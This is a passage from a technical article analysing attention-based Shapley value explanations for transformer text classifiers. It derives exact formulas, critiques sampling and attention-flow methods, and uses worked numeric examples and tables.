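The increases add up to 1.35, and a sixth of that is .225, as the formula predicts.

### Why the maximum game needs no sampling

The simplification for the mutual game also applies to the maximum game. A coalition's worth is still a sum of fixed pair weights, and the derivation holds for any fixed weights, whether they are sums, maxima, products or arbitrary numbers. Eggen and colleagues mistakenly state that the simplification does not carry over because the max function is non-linear. The function is non-linear in the entries of M, but those entries are fixed before the game begins. For tokens 1 and 3, the larger of .30 and .40 is .40 in every coalition that contains both.

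A non-linear function does block the formula if it applies to the coalition as a whole. *NeuroGame Transformer* (Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues, 2026) defines such a game, although it does so to build a new attention mechanism and not to explain an existing one. Each token has a vector, and a coalition's value is the length of the sum of its members' vectors, passed through a mild non-linear function. Suppose three tokens have vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. The lengths for one, two and three members are 1, 1.41 and 1.73, so a token adds 1 if it comes first, 0.41 if it comes second and 0.32 if it comes third. The interaction between two tokens now depends on which other tokens are present, so no fixed set of pair weights can reproduce the game. Bouchaffra and colleagues therefore estimate its Shapley values by sampling. The squared length would be a sum of fixed terms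 for single tokens and pairs, so its Shapley values would have an exact formula.

The attention-based values can be computed exactly for images too. Eggen and colleagues also mistakenly state that only sampled approximations are feasible there, because the number of coalitions grows exponentially with the number of patches. The vision transformer in their experiments cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches, which form about 10^59 coalitions but only 19,110 pairs. The formula needs just the pair weights and the 196 diagonal entries. Their text experiments show that this is practical. They report exact mutual-game scores for the IMDb film reviews, and BERT accepts up to 510 word tokens, which form 129,795 pairs. Exact computation requires exponentially many evaluations for the model game, but not for any of these three attention games.

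### A side effect of the lone-token rule

Add a fourth token to the three-token example, and let every entry in its row and column be zero. It neither gives nor receives any attention that supports the prediction, so a score of zero would be natural. The formula gives it

$$\phi_4=0+\frac14\left(0-\frac{.10+.04+.16}{3}\right)=-.025$$

The negative score comes entirely from the lone-token rule. In a quarter of all orders, the fourth token is the second to join. Before it joins, the coalition's worth is the first token's diagonal entry, .10 on average, and that worth is lost when the fourth token joins. The null-player axiom doesn't apply, because a token that lowers the worth of some coalitions is not a null player. The fourth token also changes the scores of the others, although it has no connection to them. In the mutual game, their scores change from .385, .155 and .530 to .393, .173 and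 .528.

A negative score means only that a token has weak connections and a small diagonal entry. It isn't evidence against the predicted class, because ReLU has already removed all such evidence from M. Ranking tokens by absolute value, as Eggen and colleagues do in their comparisons, causes another problem. Suppose a fifth token also has a zero diagonal entry but pair weights totaling .03. The correction for tokens 4 and 5 is then −.015, so token 4 scores −.015 and token 5 scores .015 − .015 = 0. Token 4 therefore ranks above token 5, even though it has no connections and token 5 does.

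The effect is usually negligible in long texts because the correction shrinks in proportion to 1/(N − 1). A diagonal entry that is .06 below the mean lowers a token's score by .03 in a text of three tokens but by only .0003 in a text of 200. The correction can become large if the user merges the pieces of a split word before computing the scores. If tokens 1 and 3 are two pieces of one word, summing their entries in both directions gives the merged word a diagonal entry of .10 + .30 + .40 + .16 = .96 and a pair weight of .37 with token 2. In the mutual game, the merged word then scores .645, and token 2's score falls from .155 to −.275. The full text is worth .37, much less than the merged word is worth alone.

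There are two simple repairs. One is to keep the diagonal in every coalition, so that v(S) is the sum of all entries of M between members of S, including each member's entry with itself. The other is to drop the diagonal everywhere, so that a lone token is worth nothing. Without the diagonal, the score is $\tfrac12\sum_{j\ne i}w_{ij}$, and keeping the diagonal adds $d_i$ to this. For the mutual game with the empty fourth token, the results are:

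| Token | Published rule | Keep the diagonal | Drop the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .393 | .485 | .385 |
| 2 | .173 | .225 | .185 |
| 3 | .528 | .660 | .500 |
| 4 | −.025 | 0 | 0 |

When the diagonal is kept, a token's score in the mutual game is the average of what it contributes by giving attention and by receiving it. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) proved in *Shapley Values* that when a coalition is worth the sum of all matrix entries between its members, a player's Shapley value is half of its row sum plus half of its column sum. Token 1 has a row sum of .45 and a column sum of .52, so its score is .485. Grad-SAM, by contrast, counts only the attention received.

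Keeping the diagonal is the better default because the mutual-game scores then do not depend on when the user merges split words. In the example, the pieces score .485 and .660, and the merged word scores their sum, 1.145. Without the diagonal, the pieces' scores add up to .885, but the merged word scores only .185 because the exchange between its pieces has moved to the diagonal. The diagonal entries are also part of the estimated effect of attention on the logit, since a head mixes a token's own value vector into its output with those of the other tokens. Dropping the diagonal does, however, fit the reason Eggen and colleagues gave for leaving it out of larger coalitions.

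### Weighted graphs and 2-additive games

Without the diagonal, the attention game is of a type that Deng and Papadimitriou solved in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts* (1994). The players are the nodes of a graph with weighted edges, and a coalition is worth the total weight of the edges between its members. In their example, the nodes are cities that must divide the income from the highways connecting them. In the attention game, the nodes are tokens and the edge weights are the pair weights. Deng and Papadimitriou proved that each node's Shapley value is half the total weight of its edges, and that computing all the values takes a number of operations proportional to N².

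They also proved that if no edge has a negative weight, this division gives every group of players at least as much in total as it could earn on its own. Game theorists call the set of all divisions with this property the core. ReLU makes every pair weight non-negative, so the division has this property in both repaired attention games. The published rule can violate it. The merged word in the previous example receives .645 although it is worth .96 alone, and the empty fourth token receives −.025 although it is worth 0 alone.

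Deng and Papadimitriou also showed that the Shapley value of any graph game coincides with the nucleolus, another rule of fair division. The nucleolus minimizes the largest amount by which any coalition's value exceeds its members' total share, then the next largest, and so on. Splitting each pair weight equally therefore doesn't depend on a preference for Shapley's axioms, but this doesn't make the pair weights a more accurate description of the model.

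Both repaired games also belong to the larger family of 2-additive games, a concept that Grabisch introduced. Grabisch and Roubens, in *Application of the Choquet Integral in Multicriteria Decision Making*, define it with the Möbius transform, which calculates what each group adds beyond the contributions of all its smaller subgroups. For three players, the contribution of the whole group is

$$m(\{1,2,3\})=v(\{1,2,3\})-v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1,3\})-v(\{2,3\})+v(\{1\})+v(\{2\})+v(\{3\})$$

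In a 2-additive game, this contribution is zero for every group of more than two players. The published attention games are not 2-additive. In the example, the three-way contribution is .30 in both the mutual and the maximum game, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. With either repair, it is 0. The lone-token rule therefore introduces interactions among three or more tokens into a game that Eggen and colleagues designed around pairs.

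Restricting the game to pairs saves a lot of work. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier, 2025) notes that N(N + 1)/2 numbers completely describe a 2-additive game. For 15 tokens that is 120 numbers, whereas an arbitrary game needs one for each of its 32,767 non-empty coalitions.

Pelegrina and colleagues use 2-additive games differently. They evaluate the original game on a sample of coalitions, fit a 2-additive game to the results and use its Shapley values as estimates. If the fit includes all coalitions with suitable weights, the estimates exactly equal the original game's Shapley values, even if that game is not 2-additive. Eggen and colleagues instead take the pair weights from attention and gradients and never fit them to the model's output on masked inputs. Their game has no comparable guarantee, and more computation cannot reduce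 the resulting proxy error.

One source of this error is that pair weights in a repaired attention game are never negative. Grabisch and Roubens distinguish complementary players, who are worth more together than separately, from redundant players, who are worth less together. In the attention game, the interaction between two tokens is their pair weight, so the game can represent complementary words but not redundant ones. With the probabilities from the background section for "great film", the interaction in the model game is .95 − .90 − .60 + .50 = −.05, but the pair weight in the attention game is .36. Redundancy is common in ordinary reviews, which often repeat the same judgement in several words.

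Direct evidence on how well attention reflects interactions in the model game is limited. For a few selected sentences, Eggen and colleagues compared attention weights with Shapley interaction values, which measure the joint effect of two tokens on the model's output. Raw attention correlated weakly and inconsistently with these values. The gradients of the output with respect to attention correlated more strongly, and did so across more layers and heads. This preliminary analysis gives some support to building the pair weights from gradients as well as attention.

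### What needless sampling cost

Eggen and colleagues believed the maximum game had no exact formula, so they estimated its values from 100 sampled coalitions per text. They tried drawing the coalitions at random and with KernelSHAP's probabilities, which favour very small and very large coalitions. They computed exact values only for the short film-review sentences ("SST-2 short").

The table shows F1 scores with only the top 20% of tokens left unmasked, as in the Grad-SAM ablation. All the games in the table use attention multiplied by positive gradients.

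| Source of the scores | SST-2 short | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | .627 | .630 | .570 | .746 |
| Maximum game, random sampling | .859 | .802 | .569 | .911 |
| Maximum game, kernel sampling | .886 | .799 | .804 | .912 |
| Maximum game, exact | .886 | – | – | – |
| Mutual game, exact | .877 | .823 | .810 | .911 |

On IMDb, which has the longest texts, random sampling lost almost all of the information in the attention game. Its F1 of .569 is no better than the .570 for random numbers. Comprehensiveness, the average drop in the predicted score when the top-ranked tokens are masked, suggests that a little information survived. It was .059, compared with .039 for random numbers and .125 for the exact mutual game. Kernel sampling did far better, with an F1 of .804 and a comprehensiveness of .120.

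The dashes stand for results that Eggen and colleagues considered computationally infeasible, although the exact formula would have given them immediately. Without those results, we can only judge how much sampling lowers scores on IMDb by comparing with the mutual game, which has different pair weights. The comparison is still reasonable because the two games scored similarly on the short sentences, where exact scores exist for both. F1 was .886 for the maximum game and .877 for the mutual game, and comprehensiveness was .172 and .176, a difference well within the uncertainty. The .24 gap in F1 on IMDb is far too large to come from the choice of game.

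Sampling hurt the results even more when the games used raw attention without gradients. On IMDb, F1 was .566 with random sampling and .658 with kernel sampling, compared with .779 for the exact mutual game. Raw attention scores probably differ less from token to token, because every row of an attention matrix has the same sum, so smaller errors can change the ranking.

The number of coalitions does not fully explain why random sampling fails. Suppose each sampled coalition S includes each token with probability ½, and for each token i we compute how much the coalition's worth rises when i joins the other members of S. Apart from the tiny lone-token term, this increase is the sum of the weights $w_{ij}$ for those members. Its average is $\tfrac12\sum_{j\ne i} w_{ij}$, the pair part of the Shapley value. Because the weights are non-negative, its standard deviation can't exceed that average,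 so with 100 coalitions the standard error is at most 10% of the token's score, however long the text. Errors of that size could swap tokens with similar scores but would not make the ranking no better than chance.

Eggen and colleagues say only that they used the sampled coalitions in the Shapley formula, so the cause is uncertain. The pattern could come from an estimator that compares the average worth of sampled coalitions with a given token to the average worth of those without it. The two groups also differ by chance in their other members, which adds noise. If all pair weights are equal, the standard error is about $0.1\sqrt N$ times a token's score, or 0.6 times the score for 40 tokens and 1.7 times for 300. This would fit the good results on short news items and the collapse on long reviews.

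Sampling also took more computation than the exact formula. A random coalition contains a quarter of all pairs on average, so valuing 100 coalitions takes about 25 times as many additions as the exact formula, which adds each pair weight once.

To compute exact Shapley values for the repaired games, an existing sampling program only needs to average each player's contributions over one order of joining and its reverse. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that this is exact for any game with interactions between at most two players. Each other player j comes before i in exactly one of the two orders, so i receives their pair weight once, or half of it on average. The two orders contain 2N − 1 different non-empty coalitions, so a budget of 100 would have been enough for texts of up to 50 tokens.

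KernelSHAP has a similar property if the program evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement, the set of all the other players. The estimates are then exact for such games once the sample contains N − 1 linearly independent coalitions and their complements. *PolySHAP* (2026) explains why by proving that this paired version of KernelSHAP gives the same Shapley estimates as a method that explicitly fits interactions between pairs, although KernelSHAP fits only one number per player.

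This is no longer exact under the lone-token rule. In the maximum game of the three-token example, averaging over the order 1, 2, 3 and its reverse gives .275, −.005 and .380, while the true values are .225, .095 and .330. Without the diagonal, the same average gives .225, .125 and .300, which are exactly the Shapley values of the repaired game.

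## Using attention flow through the layers instead of one averaged matrix

Averaging the layers into M loses the order in which information moves, so the CLS row of M can credit "film" for information that came from "great". Attention flow, an older method, keeps the layers separate. It treats them as a network of pipes and calculates how much each input token could send to the output. Three papers offer proofs that some version of these scores gives Shapley values, and the two later papers reject the first one's proof.

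### Capacities and maximum flow

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced attention flow and a simpler method, attention rollout. Both use a graph with a node for every token position in every layer. An edge runs from position j in one layer to position i in the next, weighted by the attention from i to j, averaged over the heads.

Information can also stay at its own position through the residual connection. To include it, Abnar and Zuidema replace each attention matrix A with

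$$C = \tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 I$$

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each row of C still sums to 1. The equal halves are a simplification, since a real layer's attention output may be much smaller or larger than the vector it joins.

Rollout treats the entries of C as proportions. It multiplies them along each route from an input token to the classification token's final position, then adds the products of all routes. Multiplying the layers' matrices in order does both steps at once.

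Attention flow treats the entries of the attention matrices as edge capacities. A flow assigns an amount to every edge. No edge may carry more than its capacity, and every node between the source and the target must pass on exactly what it receives. A maximum-flow algorithm finds the largest amount that one input token can send to the target. A single route can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity edge allows. Routes that share an edge also share its capacity, so adding up the limits of all routes can overstate the maximum.

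With the residual correction, the two-layer "great film" example has these capacities:

| Middle position | From input CLS | From input "great" | From input "film" | On to the final CLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| great | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| film | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

For "great", rollout gives 0.25 × 0.55 + 0.65 × 0.25 + 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.37. Its maximum flow is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.70, because each of the three routes carries the smaller of its two capacities. The same calculations for the other inputs give:

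| Input token | Rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.3525 | 0.65 |
| great | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| film | 0.2775 | 0.60 |
| Total | 1 | 1.95 |

The flows add up to 1.95, even though the edges into the final node can carry only 1 in total. This happens because Abnar and Zuidema compute a separate maximum flow for each input token, so each flow can use the network's full capacity.

Attention flow only partly solves the problem of the lost route. In the example where "great" acted through the "film" position, the two attention weights were 0.5 and 0.4, which become capacities of 0.25 and 0.20. "Great" can send 0.20 along this route, so it gets credit. But the input token "film" can also send 0.20, since the residual connection carries it to the same position. The capacities don't show which of the two words the logit depended on.

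### How well flow tracks a token's effect

Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a six-layer transformer that they trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with an unknown-word token and recorded how much the probability of the correct class changed, a test they call blank-out. They also computed the gradient of the output with respect to each input token. The table shows the rank correlation of each method's final-layer scores with these two measures, averaged over 2,000 sentences.

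| Scores | Blank-out | Input gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Attention flow | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Tracing attention back through the layers clearly works better than reading the last layer alone. However, raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69 on blank-out, almost the same as rollout and flow. Results were much weaker for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film-review sentences. Its correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, so none of the three was a good guide.

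Attention flow can fail to measure token importance in generative models. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) replaced individual tokens in 576 prompts and measured the effect on the answers of four Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models. In the Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts, regardless of their content. On questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, attention flow had a correlation of 0.12 with the effect of replacing a token, compared with 0.65 between the effects of two different replacements of the same token.

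This happens because each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions. A token's flow can reach the answer only through its own position or a later one, so it can't exceed the last layer's total capacity from those positions. This limit never rises from one token to the next. Jin and colleagues found that the flow exactly equalled the limit in one Qwen3 model, so the score depended only on the token's position and the last layer's attention. Abnar and Zuidema had expected a bias towards early tokens in such models and recommended normalizing for it.

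BERT has no such restriction, but a similar effect could make its tokens tie. The edges into the final classification token limit each token's separate flow to 1, and the total capacity leaving the token in the first layer also limits it. If the routes between these two sets of edges create no tighter bottleneck, every token with a first-layer capacity of at least 1 scores exactly 1. Abnar and Zuidema did observe that flow spreads its weight over a set of important tokens without distinguishing sharply between them.

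Jin and colleagues avoid rewarding tokens for having many routes by scoring only the best route. Each edge has a resistance of 1 divided by its capacity, and the best route is the one with the smallest total resistance. A single weak edge makes a route's resistance large. On the Wikipedia questions, this score correlated at 0.62 with the effect of a replacement. Keeping the layers separate can therefore work well, at least in these models and on short prompts with one-token answers, but the maximum flow is a poor way to combine them.

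### Which scores can be Shapley values?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that attention flows are Shapley values while raw attention and leave-one-out scores are not. The background section showed that their claim about raw attention holds only for a payoff in which the remaining tokens redistribute their attention. They extend the claim to rollout in one sentence, but it does not hold in general there either, because rollout scores are the Shapley values of the additive game built from them.

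A leave-one-out score is the drop in value when one player leaves the full group:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = v(\mathcal{N}) - v(\mathcal{N}\setminus\{i\})$$

Blank-out is a score of this kind. In a random order, player i joins last with probability 1/N, so its Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \frac1N\,\mathrm{LOO}_i + R_i$$

where $R_i$ comes from all the orders in which i joins earlier. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky assume that $R_i$ isn't zero and conclude that no game can have leave-one-out scores as its Shapley values. But the two are equal whenever $R_i$ is (N − 1)/N times the leave-one-out score. This happens in every additive game, where a player with a score of c adds c whether it joins first or last.

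For a given game, leave-one-out scores and Shapley values usually differ. With the masking probabilities for "great film", the leave-one-out scores are 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 for "great" and 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 for "film". The Shapley values, with the masked baseline subtracted, are 0.375 and 0.075. The difference can be much larger when tokens are redundant. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe two components that play the same critical role, where the model needs only one of them. Removing either one changes nothing, so both have a leave-one-out score of zero. If having at least one is worth 1, each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

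In the attention game without the diagonal, by contrast, leave-one-out scores and Shapley values rank tokens identically. Removing a token removes all of its pair weights, and its Shapley value is half their sum, so its leave-one-out score is exactly twice its Shapley value.

For attention flow, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky take all players from the same layer, such as the input tokens. They compute one maximum flow through the whole network and define v(S) as the amount of that flow passing through the members of S. Removing a player from S lowers v(S) by exactly that player's share of the flow, so the share is its Shapley value. The players must come from one layer because each unit of flow passes through every layer, and players in two layers would both get credit for the same unit.

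### Competition for a bottleneck

The proof depends on computing the flow only once. If the algorithm ran again for every coalition, a player's contribution could depend on who else was present. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this objection with a small network in which tokens 1 and 2 can each send 0.5 into the same node, but that node can pass on only 0.5.

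Recomputing the flow gives token 1 or token 2 alone a value of 0.5, and the two together are also worth 0.5. Whichever token joins first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25. The tokens have no direct connection, but their flows share limited capacity further along.

If a solver computes the flow once, it may return any division of the 0.5. It might give token 1 all of it and token 2 nothing, even though the two have identical positions in the network. Strictly speaking, this doesn't violate the symmetry axiom, although Metzger and colleagues suggest that it may. The solver's arbitrary choice gives the game defined by that flow the values v({1}) = 0.5 and v({2}) = 0, so its players are not interchangeable.

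Metzger and colleagues instead compute a separate maximum flow for each token, as Abnar and Zuidema did, and define a coalition's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. Equal tokens then receive equal scores. In the example, each token scores 0.5, for a total of 1, which is twice the total flow the network can carry. The scores satisfy efficiency only because the full coalition's payoff is defined as that sum. Metzger and colleagues call the correspondence to a Shapley value trivial.

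### Choosing one maximum flow

Such ties are common in attention networks. If all input tokens share one network and the classification token's final position is the only target, rollout itself describes a maximum flow, because every row of C sums to 1. In this flow, the target draws one unit from the previous layer, and each earlier position draws the amount it passes on, always in the proportions given by its row. No position carries more than one unit, so no edge exceeds its capacity, and the target receives the whole unit.

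In this network, the rollout scores are one of the possible sets of flows, which conflicts with Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's claim that flows are Shapley values and rollout scores are not. The total flow is 1 for every text and every prediction, so it does not reflect the model's confidence, although they say it does.

The other maximum flows can give very different scores. In the "great film" network, a solver could assign 0.55 to CLS, 0.45 to "great" and nothing to "film", or it could swap the two words' scores. Across all maximum flows, the share of "great" ranges from 0 to 0.70 and that of "film" from 0 to 0.60.

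Azarkhalili and Libbrecht found the same problem by solving each network twice, the second time with all edges reversed. The total flow was the same, but the routes differed. In their three-token synthetic network, each input token still passed the same amount of flow (0.85, 0.93 and 0.93), so the scores didn't change. But reversing the edges did change the token scores for the sentence "although this dog is not cute, it is very smart" and for the other sentences tested.

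They conclude that the scores can't be Shapley values, because Shapley values are unique. This conclusion is too strong, because each maximum flow defines its own additive game, and each of those games has unique Shapley values. But the attention network doesn't determine which game to use, so their other criticism, that the method isn't well defined, is accurate.

Their own method, *Generalized Attention Flow*, adds a penalty that selects a single flow. It minimizes

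$$-F-\mu\sum_e\bigl[\log f_e+\log(u_e-f_e)\bigr]$$

where F is the total flow, $f_e$ is the flow on edge e, $u_e$ is that edge's capacity, and μ is a small positive number. The penalty, called a log barrier, grows without limit as an edge gets close to empty or full. It is also strictly convex, which guarantees a single solution. As μ approaches zero, the total flow approaches the maximum. In the bottleneck example, the solution then approaches 0.25 for each token.

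If token 2's capacity drops to 0.1, the recomputed flow is 0.5 for token 1 alone, 0.1 for token 2 alone, and 0.5 for the pair. The Shapley values are then (0.5 + 0.4)/2 = 0.45 for token 1 and (0.1 + 0)/2 = 0.05 for token 2.

For the barrier, let y be the flow from token 2, so that token 1 sends 0.5 − y. The solution maximizes the sum of the logarithms for the two edges:

$$\log(0.5-y)+\log y+\log y+\log(0.1-y)$$

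Log y appears twice because y is both the flow on token 2's edge and the unused capacity on token 1's edge. Setting the derivative to zero gives 4y² − 1.8y + 0.1 = 0, so y is about 0.065 and token 1 gets 0.435.

The result also depends on how we build the graph. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht connect every input token to an extra node by an edge whose capacity equals the number of tokens. These edges have too much capacity to restrict the flow, but they add logarithmic terms to the penalty and change the scores to 0.427 and 0.073. They don't affect the scores we get by recomputing the flow for every coalition.

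| Method | Both capacities 0.5 | Token 2's capacity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One maximum flow | Any division of 0.5 | Token 2 gets 0 to 0.1, token 1 the rest of 0.5 |
| Separate maximum flows | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.1 |
| Log barrier | 0.25 and 0.25 | About 0.43 and 0.07 |
| Flow recomputed for every coalition | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.45 and 0.05 |

*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) gets a unique answer without a penalty. It uses attention to decide which tokens to credit when training a language model, and notes that raw attention violates flow conservation. In the small matrix from the background section, for instance, the row for "great" sums to 1 but its column sums to 1.5. The method reweights the edges so that flow towards the answer is conserved, then sends one unit forward from the question. It divides the flow in fixed proportions instead of maximizing anything, so there are no ties to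 break.

### Gradients as capacities

*Generalized Attention Flow* gives the right answer in the example where "great" acts through "film" if its capacities are the positive part of attention times gradient. Both steps of the route then have capacity 2, and the "film" position's attention to itself has capacity 0. "Great" can therefore send 2 and "film" can send 0, whereas the CLS row of M gave "film" more credit than "great".

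The method as defined has no edges for the residual connection, so it can miss a direct influence. Suppose the classification token attends to "great" only in layer 2, with a gradient product of 2, and layer 1 does nothing useful. The residual connection carries the word's information through layer 1, but the flow network has no edge for it, so "great" scores zero. The averaged matrix M gives it 1. Adding residual edges would fix this, but we would need to choose their capacity, and the half-and-half rule doesn't carry over to gradient products, whose rows don't sum to 1.

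The network also connects its target to all positions in the final layer. With plain attention as the capacities, the scores therefore include flow to positions that the classification head ignores. Gradient products avoid this because only the classification token's row is non-zero in the last layer. The edges from the other final positions to the target then can't carry flow. The code must delete such edges before solving because the penalty contains the logarithm of each edge's flow, which is undefined at zero.

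### What the Shapley label adds

The log barrier determines which flow to use, but the proof that its scores are Shapley values is the same as before. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht compute the flow once for the whole network and define a coalition's worth as the sum of its members' shares. Metzger and colleagues also use a sum, but of flows they compute separately. All three published proofs therefore use additive games defined from existing scores. The same proof would work for rollout or for Jin and colleagues' best-route score, so the fact that attention flow gives Shapley values is no reason to prefer it to either.

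Calling these flows Shapley values can even mislead. When a token has positive flow in one layer and none in the next, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude from the null-player axiom that the model has already extracted all the token's information about the label. But the flow may be zero only because the solver sent it another way, as with token 2 in the bottleneck.

When the maximum flow is recomputed for every coalition, a token's contribution can depend on which other tokens are present, so the Shapley average is not trivial. In the "great film" network, the scores are 0.383 for CLS, 0.333 for "great" and 0.283 for "film". The capacities alone determine each coalition's worth, so the scores don't depend on which maximum flow the solver returns. A token never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one within it, because the other tokens can only use up capacity that its flow could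 use. The game can therefore represent redundant tokens but not complementary ones, the reverse of the repaired attention games. However, this redundancy comes from shared capacity, and two words that express the same judgement may not share any.

The recomputed game also brings back the problem of computation time, because it has no known short formula and exact values require a maximum flow for each of the 2^N coalitions. The worst-case time for one flow grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, according to Abnar and Zuidema, so doubling the length of a text can make it take 16 times as long. Metzger and colleagues suggest skipping layers or averaging them together, but this discards some of the detail that attention flow is meant to keep. *FlowPrune* removes unimportant edges and layers before computing the flow, and its results on the LLaMA and LLaVA models closely match those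 of the full network.

Without pruning, attention flow can take longer than running the model. On the Wikipedia questions, Jin and colleagues needed about 73 seconds per prompt to compute a separate flow for every token. Replacing each token in turn and rerunning the model took 4.4 seconds for Qwen3 and 11.4 seconds for Llama. At those speeds, sampling coalitions of the model game would be faster than sampling coalitions of the flow game, and it would measure the prediction itself.

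## What the resulting scores say about a prediction

Each attention game gives every token one score. In the mutual game for "great film", "great" scores 0.195 and "film" scores 0.165. These scores divide 0.36 units of gradient-weighted attention between the two words, with 54% going to "great". It would be wrong to conclude that "great" added 0.195 to the probability of "positive" or that it accounts for 54% of the prediction.

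### The total is an amount of attention

The efficiency property makes the scores add up to the worth of the full set of players, whatever the game measures. In our invented example, that total is 0.56 in the CLS game, 0.36 in the mutual game and 0.95 in the model game, and only the model game's total is a probability.

The scale of M is also partly arbitrary. The heads in a layer add their effects, but M averages over them, so with 12 heads per layer the total is 12 times smaller than a sum would give. This doesn't change rankings within a text, but it makes scores hard to compare between models with different numbers of heads.

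Even with one model, the total scores of two texts aren't comparable. Suppose the model has a single head, and its logit is the sum of the products of attention and gradient. In one review, all the products are positive and add up to 5. In another, the positive products add up to 5 and the negative ones to −4. The logits are 5 and 1, which correspond to probabilities of 0.99 and 0.73, but both totals are 5 because ReLU sets the negative products to zero. A score is safer to read as a share of its own text's total, or as a rank within that text.

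The other axioms have the same limitation. Suppose the classification token gets information directly from "great", but "great" exchanges nothing useful with the other words, so all its pair weights are zero. Without the diagonal, the mutual game gives "great" a score of zero, as the null-player axiom requires, even if masking it would reverse the prediction. Symmetry likewise gives two tokens with identical pair weights the same score, although masking one may affect the prediction much more than masking the other.

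Eggen and colleagues found that attention-based scores don't necessarily match a token's exact Shapley value in the model game. They suspect that the difference comes from assuming that attention carries most of the information relevant to the output. In one of their examples, "easily my choice for one of the year's best films", the mutual game ranks "best", "easily" and "choice" in the top fifth, while SHAP, which masks words and reruns the model, selects "best", "films" and "one".

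### Low scores and evidence against the class

A score near zero can mean that a token is irrelevant to the prediction or that it counts against it. Because ReLU sets negative values to zero, "dull" may score as low as "the" in an explanation of a "positive" prediction. Negative scores don't identify the tokens that count against a prediction, since they come only from the lone-token rule.

The user can recover the missing evidence from the same two passes through the model by reversing the sign of the gradients, applying ReLU again and building a second matrix. The first matrix contains the support for the class, and the second the opposition. For example, the classification token's attention to "film" had products of 0.12 and −0.20 in the two layers, so the support is 0.12/2 = 0.06 and the opposition is 0.20/2 = 0.10.

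Subtracting one from the other gives −0.04, the average before ReLU. Because the Shapley value is linear, this also works for the final scores in the CLS and mutual games, where support minus opposition equals the score from a matrix that keeps both signs. It fails in the maximum game because taking the larger of two entries isn't linear. Showing both numbers is better than showing only the difference, which would make a word with 0.50 for and 0.50 against look the same as a word with no influence.

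### Two synonyms

ReLU also prevents the pair weights from expressing redundancy. Take a review that contains both "superb" and "excellent", and suppose either word is enough for the full prediction. With the masked baseline subtracted, each word is worth 0.45 alone and the two together are still worth 0.45. Compare this with a review in which two words achieve nothing separately but are worth 0.45 together:

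| Coalition | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| First word alone | 0.45 | 0 |
| Second word alone | 0.45 | 0 |
| Both words | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Worth together minus worth apart | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| Shapley value of each word | 0.225 | 0.225 |

The two reviews have the same Shapley values, but deleting one word has no effect in the first and removes the whole effect in the second. In the model game, the user can tell the reviews apart by looking up the coalition values. A repaired attention game can reproduce only the right-hand column. If it keeps the diagonal, the value of the two words together is the sum of their separate values plus a non-negative pair weight, so two words with separate values of 0.45 must have a joint value of at least 0.90.

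A game is convex if a player's contribution to a coalition never shrinks when other players are added to that coalition. *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games* (Chang, Lee and Choi, 2025) proves that a game is convex exactly when no pair of players has a negative interaction in any coalition. The repaired attention games are therefore always convex, even when the model they describe is not. Chang and colleagues expect transformers to be non-convex, partly because of the softmax in attention.

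They also argue that the Shapley value gives redundant players too little. In one of their examples, player 8 can produce 7 alone, but three others can each produce 6 in its place, and only the largest amount counts. Player 4 can produce 4 alone, and its three possible replacements can produce only 1 each. The Shapley values are 2.5 for player 8 and 3.25 for player 4. Their alternative adds up only the positive interactions and gives the two players 7 and 4, but it gives up efficiency. A value of 2.5 is a reasonable share of a fixed total but a poor measure of what player 8 could do alone. The alternative would change nothing in a repaired attention game, which has no negative interactions.

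Some redundancy appears only because the user measures probabilities instead of logits. Suppose the logit is 0 with both synonyms masked, 3 with either one visible and 6 with both. Each synonym adds 3 to the logit whether or not the other is visible. But the probabilities are 0.50, 0.953 and 0.998, so the effect of showing both synonyms differs from the sum of their separate effects by 0.998 − 0.953 − 0.953 + 0.50 = −0.408. There is no reason to expect an attention game based on the logit to represent this kind of redundancy.

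Redundancy inside the network is more serious because it can also make the gradients vanish. Chang and colleagues use the function

$$10\,\sigma(7x_1+6x_2)+10\,\sigma(2x_3+0.1x_4)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, which levels off at 1, and each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. Either of the first two features nearly saturates the first sigmoid. The Shapley values of features 1 and 3 are 2.51 and 3.73. If we instead multiply each feature by its gradient with all features present, as the entries of M do with attention, feature 1 gets 0.0002 and feature 3 gets 1.94. The Shapley value of the original game gives feature 1 about half of what it adds alone, but the gradient product makes it almost disappear. Two synonyms could thus both score near zero in an attention game even though the prediction depends on having one of them.

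### Well-connected tokens

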